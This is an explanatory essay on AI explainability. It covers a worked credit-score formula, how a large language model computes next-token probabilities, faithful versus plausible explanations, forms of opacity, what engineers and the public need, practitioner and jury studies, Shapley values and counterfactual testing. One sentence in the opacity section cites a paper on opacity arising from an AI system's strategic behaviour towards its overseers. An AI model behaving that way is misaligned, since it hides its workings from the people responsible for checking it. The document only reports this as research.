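# Explaining AI models to engineers and to the public, and whether complexity prevents it

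## What does it mean to explain how a model turns an input into an output?

Explaining an AI model means saying why it produced a certain output or why it behaves in a certain way. Engineers, who build, test and maintain the model, mostly want to find faults and fix them. The public (users, people whose loan or benefit claim depends on a model, citizens who judge its use) wants to understand what the model does, and sometimes to contest it. How far complexity prevents explanation depends on the model and on what the person wants to know, although both groups are often told that modern models are too complex to explain. A model that fits on one line makes it easier to see why both the model and the question matter.

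### A credit score worked by hand

A model is a program that turns an input into an output, and whose behaviour depends on numbers that come from data. Those numbers are its parameters. Imagine a lender that scores loan applicants like this:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at the address, less 8 if income is under 45 and there is at least one missed payment

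Approval needs 50 points. Somebody applies with an income of 40,000 euros, one missed payment and three years at the same address.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | | 20 |
| Income | 0.5 × 40 | +20 |
| Missed payments | 10 × 1 | −10 |
| Years at the address | 2 × 3 | +6 |
| Income under 45 with a missed payment | | −8 |
| Score | | 28 |

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant based on a sum calculated from their income, missed payments and years at their address. Anyone can check the sum by hand, for this applicant or any other. Engineers call such a model inherently interpretable because it is small enough for a person to follow the whole computation. They call its input variables features.

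A loan officer could guess the 0.5 and the 10, but in machine learning a computer finds them by training on records of past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. It starts with arbitrary parameters, compares the scores they give with what the borrowers went on to do, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Nobody at the lender needs to have decided that a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, though people did decide which features to include, which loans to use, and where to put the cut-off of 50.

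SCHUFA, the German credit agency, scores consumers by adding up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and advertises that they can redo the addition themselves. A person's oldest bank contract, for example, earns 0 points if it is less than three months old and 69 if it is at least 20 years old. Until March 2026 the agency used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, and critics had long called that method over-complicated and opaque.

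### From text to the next token

A large language model is also a program with parameters, but it has far more of them. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Designs differ in detail from company to company, but Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent models structurally very similar to GPT-2, from 2019, so one description of the path from input to output covers most of them.

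Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good example because anyone can download its parameters. It has 2.8 trillion of them, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* described it as the largest open model anyone had released. Mistral's Large 4, released in October, is newer but has only 1 trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

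If the input is "The bank refused the", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries. The software then looks up each token in a table to get a list of 7,168 numbers. The table is part of the parameters, so its contents are also learned in training.

The lists now pass through 93 layers, each of which does two jobs. The first, attention, mixes numbers from earlier positions into the list at each position, so that the list for the final "the" comes to depend on "bank" and "refused". The second job changes each list separately. The program multiplies the list's numbers by parameters, adds up the products, puts the results through a simple non-linear function and multiplies again. In all but one of Kimi K3's layers, the parameters for this second job sit in 896 blocks, which engineers call experts,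 a somewhat misleading name. A small calculation selects 16 of these blocks for each token, and two further blocks always run. So only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are used to process any one token.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input. In the credit score, the nearest equivalents are the +20 and the −10 in the table. The credit score also has a single rule that depends on two features at once, the 8-point penalty. Non-linear steps let a network contain enormous numbers of such combinations, and later layers can combine the results of earlier ones.

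After the last layer the program converts the final list into one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. It then turns the raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which z stands for a token's raw score:

probability of token i = e^(z_i) ÷ the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j

If only three tokens existed, with raw scores of 3 for "loan", 2 for "application" and 0 for "weather", their probabilities would be about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The program picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

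All of this is arithmetic. Producing the raw scores, a tiny part of the work, takes about 1.1 billion multiplications (7,168 × 160,000). Somebody with the parameters and enough hardware can rerun an input and store every activation, but even this complete record doesn't explain why "loan" scored higher than "application". Each number in the credit score has a label, such as "missed payments" for the −10, but the 4,000th number in a list at layer 57 has none. Researchers have to find out what it represents, if it represents anything by itself.

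### Four things an explanation can be about

A person who wants the credit score explained may have any of four things in mind. The first is its purpose and design, including why the lender uses a score at all, why years at an address count, and who chose 50. The second is its data and testing, including which past loans were used in training, how often the score turned out wrong, and for which applicants. The formula covers neither of these. It does cover the third, which is the model's general behaviour across everybody who might apply. The fourth is a single decision, which the table above covers.

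Even for one decision, the lender can choose what to report. It could list the points, divide the 8-point penalty fairly between income and missed payments (engineers use Shapley values for this), or give a counterfactual, which states what change would have led to approval. Transparency is a broader term for giving an audience relevant information about any of the four.

With a model this small, explaining its general behaviour is almost the same task as explaining its single decisions, but the two tasks differ for larger models. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) uses the example of a decision tree, a model that sends each case down a branching series of tests, such as whether income is under 45. A person can understand all of a small tree and so explain every prediction it makes. A large tree is too much to understand as a whole, but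 if it is not too deep, the few tests on one applicant's path still explain that applicant's result. So a lender could give every refused customer a correct reason even if nobody on its staff could describe what the tree does in general.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints about SCHUFA's new score that reached advice centres between March and May 2026. One person wanted to know what a flat had to do with finances. Another objected to losing points for regularly comparing prices and changing providers. These people knew which criterion had cost them points but not why the score used it, and showing how the points add up would not explain that.

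Other complaints in the same collection concern ratings that dropped, in one case from "excellent" to "acceptable", when the new score replaced the old one. Some people who asked why got only general remarks about the method. The published points could not have settled the matter anyway. A drop from one score to the other is a difference between two models, and the twelve criteria account for only one of them. (vzbv's cases are striking ones from its advice work, so they give no idea of how common such complaints are.)

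Open language models are often released without a full account of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. An engineer can download such a model and record every activation in it, but still not know all the texts it was trained on.

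### Faithful and merely plausible

Suppose the lender's refusal letter gives frequent job changes as the reason. This explanation is plausible, because a lender might care about job changes, but it is false, because the formula has no input for jobs.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) centres on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. An explanation can have either without the other. The credit score's table is faithful because it is the computation. A post-hoc explanation may not be, because a separate method produces it afterwards, for a model that nobody can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second component that writes a justification for each of a model's decisions, after training on justifications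 that people wrote. It learns to write text that resembles a human explanation, but nothing in that training ties the text to the first model's computation. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

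Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer to a question and predicts its answer to a slightly altered one, once with the model's explanation and once without. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate. The letter about job changes fails this test because an observer who believed it would expect a steady career to raise the score, but the score stays at 28. The table passes because an observer who has both it and the formula can predict every score exactly.

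This is a good test of whether an explanation is useful, but a useful explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose nearly all of the lender's applicants with a short time at their address are tenants. "Tenants get lower scores" would then help an observer predict many results, although the formula contains nothing about tenancy. The test catches this only if the altered cases include some unusual ones, such as a tenant who has lived at the same address for thirty years. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes a related complaint about the field in general, which is that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts can vary from one task or model to another. The thesis attributes this to a decision process that nobody can observe directly. That needs qualifying for an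 open model, where researchers can observe every number but cannot simply look up which ones amount to a reason.

### Three forms of opacity

Opacity is an audience's inability to see or understand how a model works, whatever the cause. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and workings of machine learning itself. Writers had often conflated them, and John Danaher admits to having done so in his blog post about Burrell's paper, *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016). Some still use "opacity" to mean only the third, and *Data over dialogue* (2025), on AI in medicine, does so explicitly. The distinction matters because a remedy for one form of opacity may do nothing for another, as the credit score can illustrate.

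If the lender keeps the formula secret, the applicant learns only that they were refused, even though the lender could explain the model in five minutes. According to Danaher, the usual motives for secrecy are to stop competitors from copying the model and to stop people from gaming it. There is some risk of gaming here, since an applicant with a missed payment who knew about the rule at 45 could gain 8.5 points by rounding an income of 44,000 euros up to 45,000. Because the obstacle is secrecy, the remedy is disclosure, which may require a law, or an independent auditor who inspects the formula and keeps it confidential, rather than better computer science.

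Now let the lender publish the formula, but as a line of program code:

`20 + 0.5*inc - 10*mp + 2*yrs - 8*(inc < 45 and mp > 0)`

This is full disclosure for a programmer, but it does little for an applicant who has never seen code, and a second law demanding publication would not change that. Danaher suggests teaching programming in schools and mentions Burrell's idea of training specialist journalists to explain code to everyone else. A worked table is a quicker way to explain the decision to one refused applicant.

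Finally, suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network trained on thousands of details from each applicant's bank statements. Even if the lender publishes every parameter and the applicant is a software engineer, the applicant still can't understand how the network reached its decision. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

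Part of that mismatch comes from the number of parameters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a model may still be unable to go through so many connections and weights (most parameters are weights). At one parameter a second, the 104 billion used for a single Kimi K3 token would take about 3,300 years to read. The blog Crooked Timber (2026), paraphrasing the philosopher Paul Humphreys, defines a process as opaque to people who cannot survey its steps in time for the decision they have to make. Human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way. But unlimited time would not remove the whole problem, because the numbers that training produces need not correspond to any concept a person already has.

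There is less agreement about how to address this third form. Danaher thought the only solution was to redesign the system so that it does not rely on such mechanisms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that building explanation capacities into a system can address both this form and the lack of technical training. It treats secrecy as the hardest form to address, whereas Danaher thought it should be the easiest to end. They are probably judging secrecy by different measures, since publishing a formula requires no invention but someone has to make the owner do it. They do disagree about machine learning, and Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, later challenged Burrell's diagnosis itself. The 2018 solution works only to the extent that the added explanations are faithful. A fluent but unfaithful letter about job changes would leave the applicant assessed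 by the neural network as ignorant as before, and less likely to notice.

One model can also be opaque in several ways at once, and a remedy may remove only some of them. Moonshot AI ended any secrecy about Kimi K3's parameters by publishing them, but this did not shorten the 3,300 years. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Burrell's principle that different forms of opacity need different remedies to the institutions that oversee AI. It also adds forms, including opacity that comes from the system's own strategic behaviour towards its overseers, which Burrell's scheme had no category for. Publishing a formula or teaching people to read code would not remedy that form.

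## Who wants an explanation, and what does each audience need?

An engineer at the lender and an applicant it refused may both ask why a score came out at 28, but the engineer is looking for faults and the applicant for a way to challenge or change the result. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) describe this difference using two terms from software engineering, verification (checking that a system is built correctly) and validation (checking that it is the right system to build). They suggest, as an admitted generalisation, that developers focus on verification and so want to see a model's inner workings, while users and critics care more about what the model does.

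The groups within the public differ from one another as well. A loan officer works directly with the scores, whereas the applicant may never see the model at all. Preece and colleagues put an insurance company's staff and its clients in one community of users, but a loan officer may be able to overrule a score and an applicant can't. For the lender's model, the four audiences compare roughly like this:

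| Audience | Wants to | Usually knows | Has access to | Can test an explanation by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | Find and fix faults | How models work | Parameters, data, past results | Changing an input and rerunning the model |
| Users (loan officers) | Decide whether to rely on a score | Lending | Scores for many applicants | Comparing scores with their own judgement |
| People affected (applicants) | Correct, contest or change a decision | Their own circumstances | One result, perhaps a letter | Checking the facts in the letter |
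| Citizens | Judge whether the lender should use the model | Little about this model | Whatever the lender or a regulator publishes | Relying on auditors, journalists or researchers |

The applicant knows some things the engineer doesn't. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant will spot the mistake at once, while the engineer sees a formula working as intended.

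But engineers can catch a false explanation much more easily. An engineer could check the letter about job changes against the formula. The applicant can only compare it with their own life, and if they have changed jobs often, the false explanation will seem more convincing. A chatbot user is better placed than the applicant, because they can reword a question and see whether the answer changes.

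### Who received explanations in 2020

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) used interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations to find out who was getting explanations in practice. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, led these interviews and asked what problems they had at work and whether explanations would help. Most struggled to find out why a model performed badly on certain inputs. Several worried that incoming data would drift away from the training data, and financial firms had to get their models through internal audits. One company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer customer complaints.

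The other group, about thirty people from around twenty organisations, described explanations that their organisations had actually deployed. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The rest were professors who had advised companies. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the deployed uses:

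| Field | Purpose of the model | Type of explanation | Who received it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature importance | Engineers |
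| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature importance | Quality assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Medicare access | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Adversarial perturbation | Quality assurance engineers |

Feature importance scores how much each input contributed to the output, most often using Shapley values. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the model get it wrong. Engineers received five of the eight kinds of explanation, other professionals received three, and borrowers and policyholders received none. The organisations judged these explanations by mathematical criteria, such as whether the feature scores add up to the model's output, none of which measured whether the recipient understood the explanation.

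One organisation helped lenders explain their credit models. Before launching a model, risk analysts checked the Shapley values to see whether it relied on the same features as a human would. Customer support staff could also use the values to tell someone, for example, that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customers did not see the explanations directly, but the organisation hoped to offer this eventually.

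The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis, so some organisations wanted an expert to check each explanation before anybody else saw it. Some explanations took too long to compute. Counterfactuals that a person could act on were hard to generate. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can leak information about the model or its training data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for.

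An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past drivers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow to offer to customers. When the company did run it, many of the influential drivers were extreme cases that affected everybody's prediction, so a customer who expected to see similar drivers would have seen very unusual ones.

The second group had deployed explanations of single outputs, but none of a model's general behaviour. Citizens who want to judge the use of a model need the general kind, so they were even further than applicants from getting what they needed.

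These findings date from 2020, when the models mostly scored or classified things and chatbots based on large language models had yet to reach the public. The sample also favoured organisations that had joined a responsible-AI body, which were probably keener on explanations than the average company. That makes it more striking that so few of their explanations reached the public.

### What practitioners have reported since

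For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners between July 2022 and February 2023. Fourteen worked at MoovAI, a Montreal company and the study's industrial partner, and most of the others were found through GitHub. Only one of the 42 reported using explanation techniques in production to increase trust. Others said the output of these techniques was hard to pass on to customers or managers because interpreting it required technical knowledge. Some didn't believe the output themselves. One had seen Shapley values show a positive contribution from a variable that should have had a negative one, and complained that this produced "more questions than answers".

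One in 42 is very few, even allowing for two problems with the count. The interviews covered quality problems of every kind, from data collection to maintenance, so someone who used explanations without any trouble may not have mentioned them. The researchers also dropped six of the 42 interviews from their analysis, three of them because the person had never worked on a machine learning system.

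*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, September 2026) reports on interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *LA Times*. Seven of the nine personalise their recommendations. No interviewee said their organisation used explanation algorithms for any purpose, though one thought that engineers who wanted to use feature attribution for debugging probably used it. When a recommendation looks wrong, some teams check the results for a few users by hand.

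Three of the organisations do have dashboards that show newsroom editors how the recommender behaves. One interviewee said the recommender had linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to something about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors said this might be inappropriate. An editor can see what is wrong with such a pairing without knowing which numbers produced it.

These interviews qualify the 2020 finding that engineers are the main audience for explanations. Bhatt and colleagues asked their second group about deployed explanations, so the finding applies only where explanations were in use. In news, engineers largely work without them. But news is only one industry, and its stakes for any single reader are low, so the interviews can't show how practice has changed in lending or medicine.

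People who use explanation tools mostly find them helpful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of the tools, and 26 called them moderately or significantly helpful. Twenty had wanted to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. These answers don't show whether the tools improve debugging, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Fifteen respondents had found it difficult to explain results to end users, and 15 had not known how to check an explanation's quality. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which draws on interviews in industry and academia, also identifies the difficulty of checking quality. Only four of the 34 survey respondents had run a user study.

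### What the public asks for

The most detailed evidence on how much people value an explanation comes from two citizens' juries in England, in which members of the public heard from experts, discussed a policy question and voted on it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries with a research centre for patient safety. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should provide explanations even if that makes their decisions less accurate. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

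Each jury considered four scenarios and chose between three imaginary systems. System A was 75 per cent accurate and gave a full explanation, so that somebody could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was 85 per cent accurate and revealed which variables mattered but not how. System C was 95 per cent accurate and explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted very differently from one scenario to the next, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021):

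| Scenario | A (75%, full) | B (85%, partial) | C (95%, none) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) found that no juror wanted explanations in every context, and most thought them less important where a human decision-maker wouldn't normally give one. In the criminal justice scenario, 15 jurors would accept 25 wrong decisions in every hundred instead of five to get a full explanation. Almost nobody would accept that trade-off for a medical decision. One juror compared a kidney match to the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors thought feedback would help applicants do better next time, and they doubted there was one best candidate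 for a system to find. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to challenge a biased decision, and some doubted that a computer could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend.

The votes depend heavily on the options jurors were given. The organisers invented the accuracy figures and offered no system that was both accurate and explained, even though some experts think the trade-off is artificial. They also chose a kidney patient and a Stroke Association support worker to speak about the medical scenarios, but for the other two scenarios they chose recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not job applicants or offenders.

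McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the same juries differently, stressing ambivalence. The figures partly support this. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, yet 33 chose system C, which gave none. So a vote for system C doesn't mean the juror saw no value in an explanation.

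The RSA, a British charity, also ran juries around the same time. Its *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants worried about unexplained hiring decisions and wanted an external body to audit employers. For police stop-and-search, they wanted a human to oversee the decisions.

More recent evidence suggests that people also want to know about the checks on a model. For *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) interviewed diabetes patients, medical professionals and regulators while preparing an experiment on an eye-screening tool. Based on their own research and earlier design studies, they report that end users tend not to want detailed technical explanations, which they expect not to understand. These users would rather know that a model is in use, what data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it. The people who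 complained about SCHUFA's score instead wanted to know why a criterion counted at all. All of these requests can be met without tracing an output through billions of parameters.

### Why so few explanations reach the public

Technical limits are part of the answer. The insurer could not have shown drivers a useful explanation, and an engineer who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful has a good reason not to send it to a customer. But the lenders in the 2020 interviews already had Shapley values for individual applicants, so calculating them was not the obstacle. In March 2019 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, held discussions with industry. Some of the executives there thought that organisations could explain their decisions and were using technical infeasibility as an excuse, when the real problem was cost. That was their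 impression of other organisations, and it predates today's language models, but they had little reason to exaggerate how easy compliance would be.

The evidence for weak incentives is stronger. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) draws on survey responses and interviews from 59 people who build AI systems. It found that builders concentrated on accuracy and debugging, and that their organisations' leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because they felt little legal pressure. Only 19 people finished the whole survey, but all the respondents already worked on transparency, so a broader sample would probably have shown even less interest. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. A participant from a financial institution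 said that data scientists look after their careers and will only bother with explanations when they have to.

News engineers often blame the lack of explanations on a lack of demand. One told Kareem and colleagues that only one person, a student interested in the subject, had got in touch during the recommender's first year. Another said that the team discussed explanations for readers about twice a year but wasn't convinced readers wanted them. They may be right about news, but a lack of requests is weak evidence. As a policymaker at the 2020 workshop pointed out, most people don't know when they are interacting with AI, and they can hardly ask for an explanation of something they don't know is there. The juries also suggest that demand depends on what is at stake and what a person could do with the answer, so a lender can't infer much from how few newspaper readers ask.

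Even a willing organisation may lack the skills to explain its model. Nahar and colleagues asked 194 participants on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, all with some training in explanation techniques, to spend about eight hours writing explanations of the eye-screening tool. The researchers varied the policy that participants had to follow, from one sentence to a detailed list of requirements, and in a second experiment they enforced it more strictly. More detail made little difference. Stricter enforcement improved formal compliance, but most of the explanations remained unsuitable for nurses and patients. Participants could generally use the software that produces technical explanations, but they wrote up the results as if for another developer.

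A company with professional designers might well do better than students working to a deadline. But according to Nahar and colleagues, most projects have no access to anyone trained in explaining models to the public, so the people who built the model have to do it.

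## How do engineers trace an output back to its causes?

An engineer can see why the lender refused an applicant by reading the formula. A neural network's parameters have no labels, so engineers need other methods. Shapley values, the most common kind of explanation in the 2020 interviews, divide an output among the input features. In counterfactual tests, engineers change the input and rerun the model. Natural language autoencoders, a newer method from the AI company Anthropic, turn a language model's activations into English. Shapley values and counterfactual tests also work on the lender's formula, so engineers can compare the results with what the formula does.

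### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning, they divide the difference between two outputs among the features. The engineer therefore needs a reference applicant to compare with the refused one. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 50,000 euros, no missed payments and five years at the same address, which gives a score of 55. The refused applicant scored 28, so the gap to explain is 27 points.

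One approach is to start from the reference applicant and swap in the refused applicant's details one at a time, noting how far the score falls at each step. But the result depends on the order. If income changes first, the score falls by 5 points. If the missed payment is already there, the same change in income costs 13 points, because it also sets off the 8-point penalty for combining a missed payment with an income under 45. Shapley values avoid the choice by averaging over every possible order:

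| Order of the changes | Income | Missed payment | Years at the address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, missed payment, years | −5 | −18 | −4 |
| Income, years, missed payment | −5 | −18 | −4 |
| Missed payment, income, years | −13 | −10 | −4 |
| Missed payment, years, income | −13 | −10 | −4 |
| Years, income, missed payment | −5 | −18 | −4 |
| Years, missed payment, income | −13 | −10 | −4 |
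| Average (Shapley value) | −9 | −14 | −4 |

The three averages add up to −27, the whole gap. Income alone takes off 5 points, and the missed payment alone takes off 10. Together they take off another 8, which the averaging splits equally between them.

The general formula for the Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = sum over all sets S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

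Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j, including the empty set. S contains |S| features, and v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For income, the sum is ⅓ × (−5) + ⅙ × (−13) + ⅙ × (−5) + ⅓ × (−13) = −9.

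Each v(S) takes one run of the model. Three features need eight runs, but thirty would need more than a billion, so engineers use software, such as the popular package SHAP, that estimates the values from a sample. Mixing applicants can also produce people who could not exist. If a model used age and years in work, some mixtures might be 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience, and the model's outputs for them would affect the explanation.

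The choice of reference applicant matters more. Here is the same refusal against three different ones, all of whom the lender would approve:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Missed payment | Years at the address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 50, no missed payments, 5 years | 55 | −9 | −14 | −4 |
| Income 40, no missed payments, 5 years | 50 | 0 | −18 | −4 |
| Income 60, one missed payment, 5 years | 50 | −18 | 0 | −4 |

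An engineer using the second row could tell the applicant that income had nothing to do with the refusal, while an engineer using the third could say the same about the missed payment. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. The missed payment accounts for 52 per cent of the gap in the first row, 82 per cent in the second and none in the third, and a percentage alone doesn't show who the applicant was compared with. SHAP normally compares an applicant with many people from the training data and averages the results. This is less arbitrary than picking one person, but somebody still has to decide whether to average over all past applicants or only the approved ones.

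Shapley values also describe how a model uses its features, which can differ from how those features relate to the outcome it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that a feature can get a nonzero Shapley value even when it has no statistical link to that outcome. Suppose the income on a loan application includes a holiday bonus if the person applies in December. The month is unrelated to whether they will repay, but a model could use it to correct the income figure, and the month would then get a nonzero Shapley value. That value would describe the model accurately, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that December applicants are riskier.

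### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Engineers often want to use Shapley values to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that in general this doesn't work. Their theorems cover any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

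A Shapley value doesn't show how a small change in a feature would affect the output. Suppose two networks score applicants on income alone. Network A's score rises steadily from 28 at an income of 40 to 55 at an income of 50. Network B gives the same scores at 40 and 50, but its score falls to 26 at 42 before rising. For an applicant earning 40, measured against a reference income of 50, income has a Shapley value of −27 in both networks, because it is the only feature and must account for the whole difference in score. Yet a small rise in income would help that applicant under network A and hurt them under network B.

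Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist under two assumptions. First, the reference data must include some values of the feature outside the small range the engineer is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow a line with a bend or two outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. The family then contains a model for every combination of behaviour near the applicant and feature score.

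Now suppose an engineer has a rule for telling, from the feature scores alone, whether a model's output rises or falls with income. Call the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model its sensitivity, and its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one its specificity. The main theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule can improve on that trade-off. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters locally at all. Even in the lender's formula, a feature can score zero and still matter. In the second row of the table above, income scores zero, yet raising the refused applicant's income to 45 would add 10.5 points. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding entry criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

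These are worst-case results, and they would matter little if the methods worked well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and comparing the feature scores with what happened when they changed each feature slightly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On some of the five tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input did much better. No method worked well on the three image datasets, but those results are less worrying for a lender than the tabular ones, and the test was rather harsh, because each feature was a single pixel and hardly anybody needs to know what one pixel does.

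Despite these theorems, engineers can still get reliable answers in some cases. If the model is linear, all these methods give the right answer. The gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's exact position) is reliable for tiny changes. An engineer can also always run the model on many slightly changed inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. If a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent, five runs at random points have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features together takes about 20,000.

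Engineers can also assign an effect to a group of features instead of forcing it onto a single one. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves its own impossibility result, for much simpler models with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups to avoid the problem. The refused applicant's scores would then be −5 for income, −10 for the missed payment, −4 for years at the address and −8 for the combination of income and missed payment. These still add up to −27, but they also show that a rule links two of the features, which is not visible in the usual Shapley values.

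### Changing the input and rerunning the model

Running the model again on a changed input is called counterfactual testing. It needs no reference applicant and no averaging, only a question about a specific change. The engineer edits the applicant's details, runs the formula and reads the new score:

| Change to the refused applicant | New score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment removed | 46 | Refused |
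| Missed payment removed, income raised to 48 | 50 | Approved |
| Missed payment removed, 5 years at the address | 50 | Approved |
| Income raised to 68 | 50 | Approved |
| 14 years at the address | 50 | Approved |

Removing the missed payment adds 18 points, more than its Shapley value of 14, because it also removes the whole joint penalty, but the applicant still doesn't get a loan. The missed payment was the largest item in the Shapley explanation, so an applicant who saw only that explanation might well spend months clearing it up and be refused again.

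The table also shows a weakness of the method. Four different changes lead to approval, each is a true counterfactual, and the formula doesn't rank them. An engineer or a piece of software has to choose one, usually the smallest or most practical. "Smallest" needs a definition, since there is no natural way to compare a year at an address with a thousand euros. The result doesn't show how the model works inside, either. With a neural network, an engineer might find that raising income to 68 changes the decision without learning whether the effect of income depends on a threshold, a gradual slope or a combination with another input.

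Engineers can test a suspected cause of a language model's output by changing the input text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely cause, but when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

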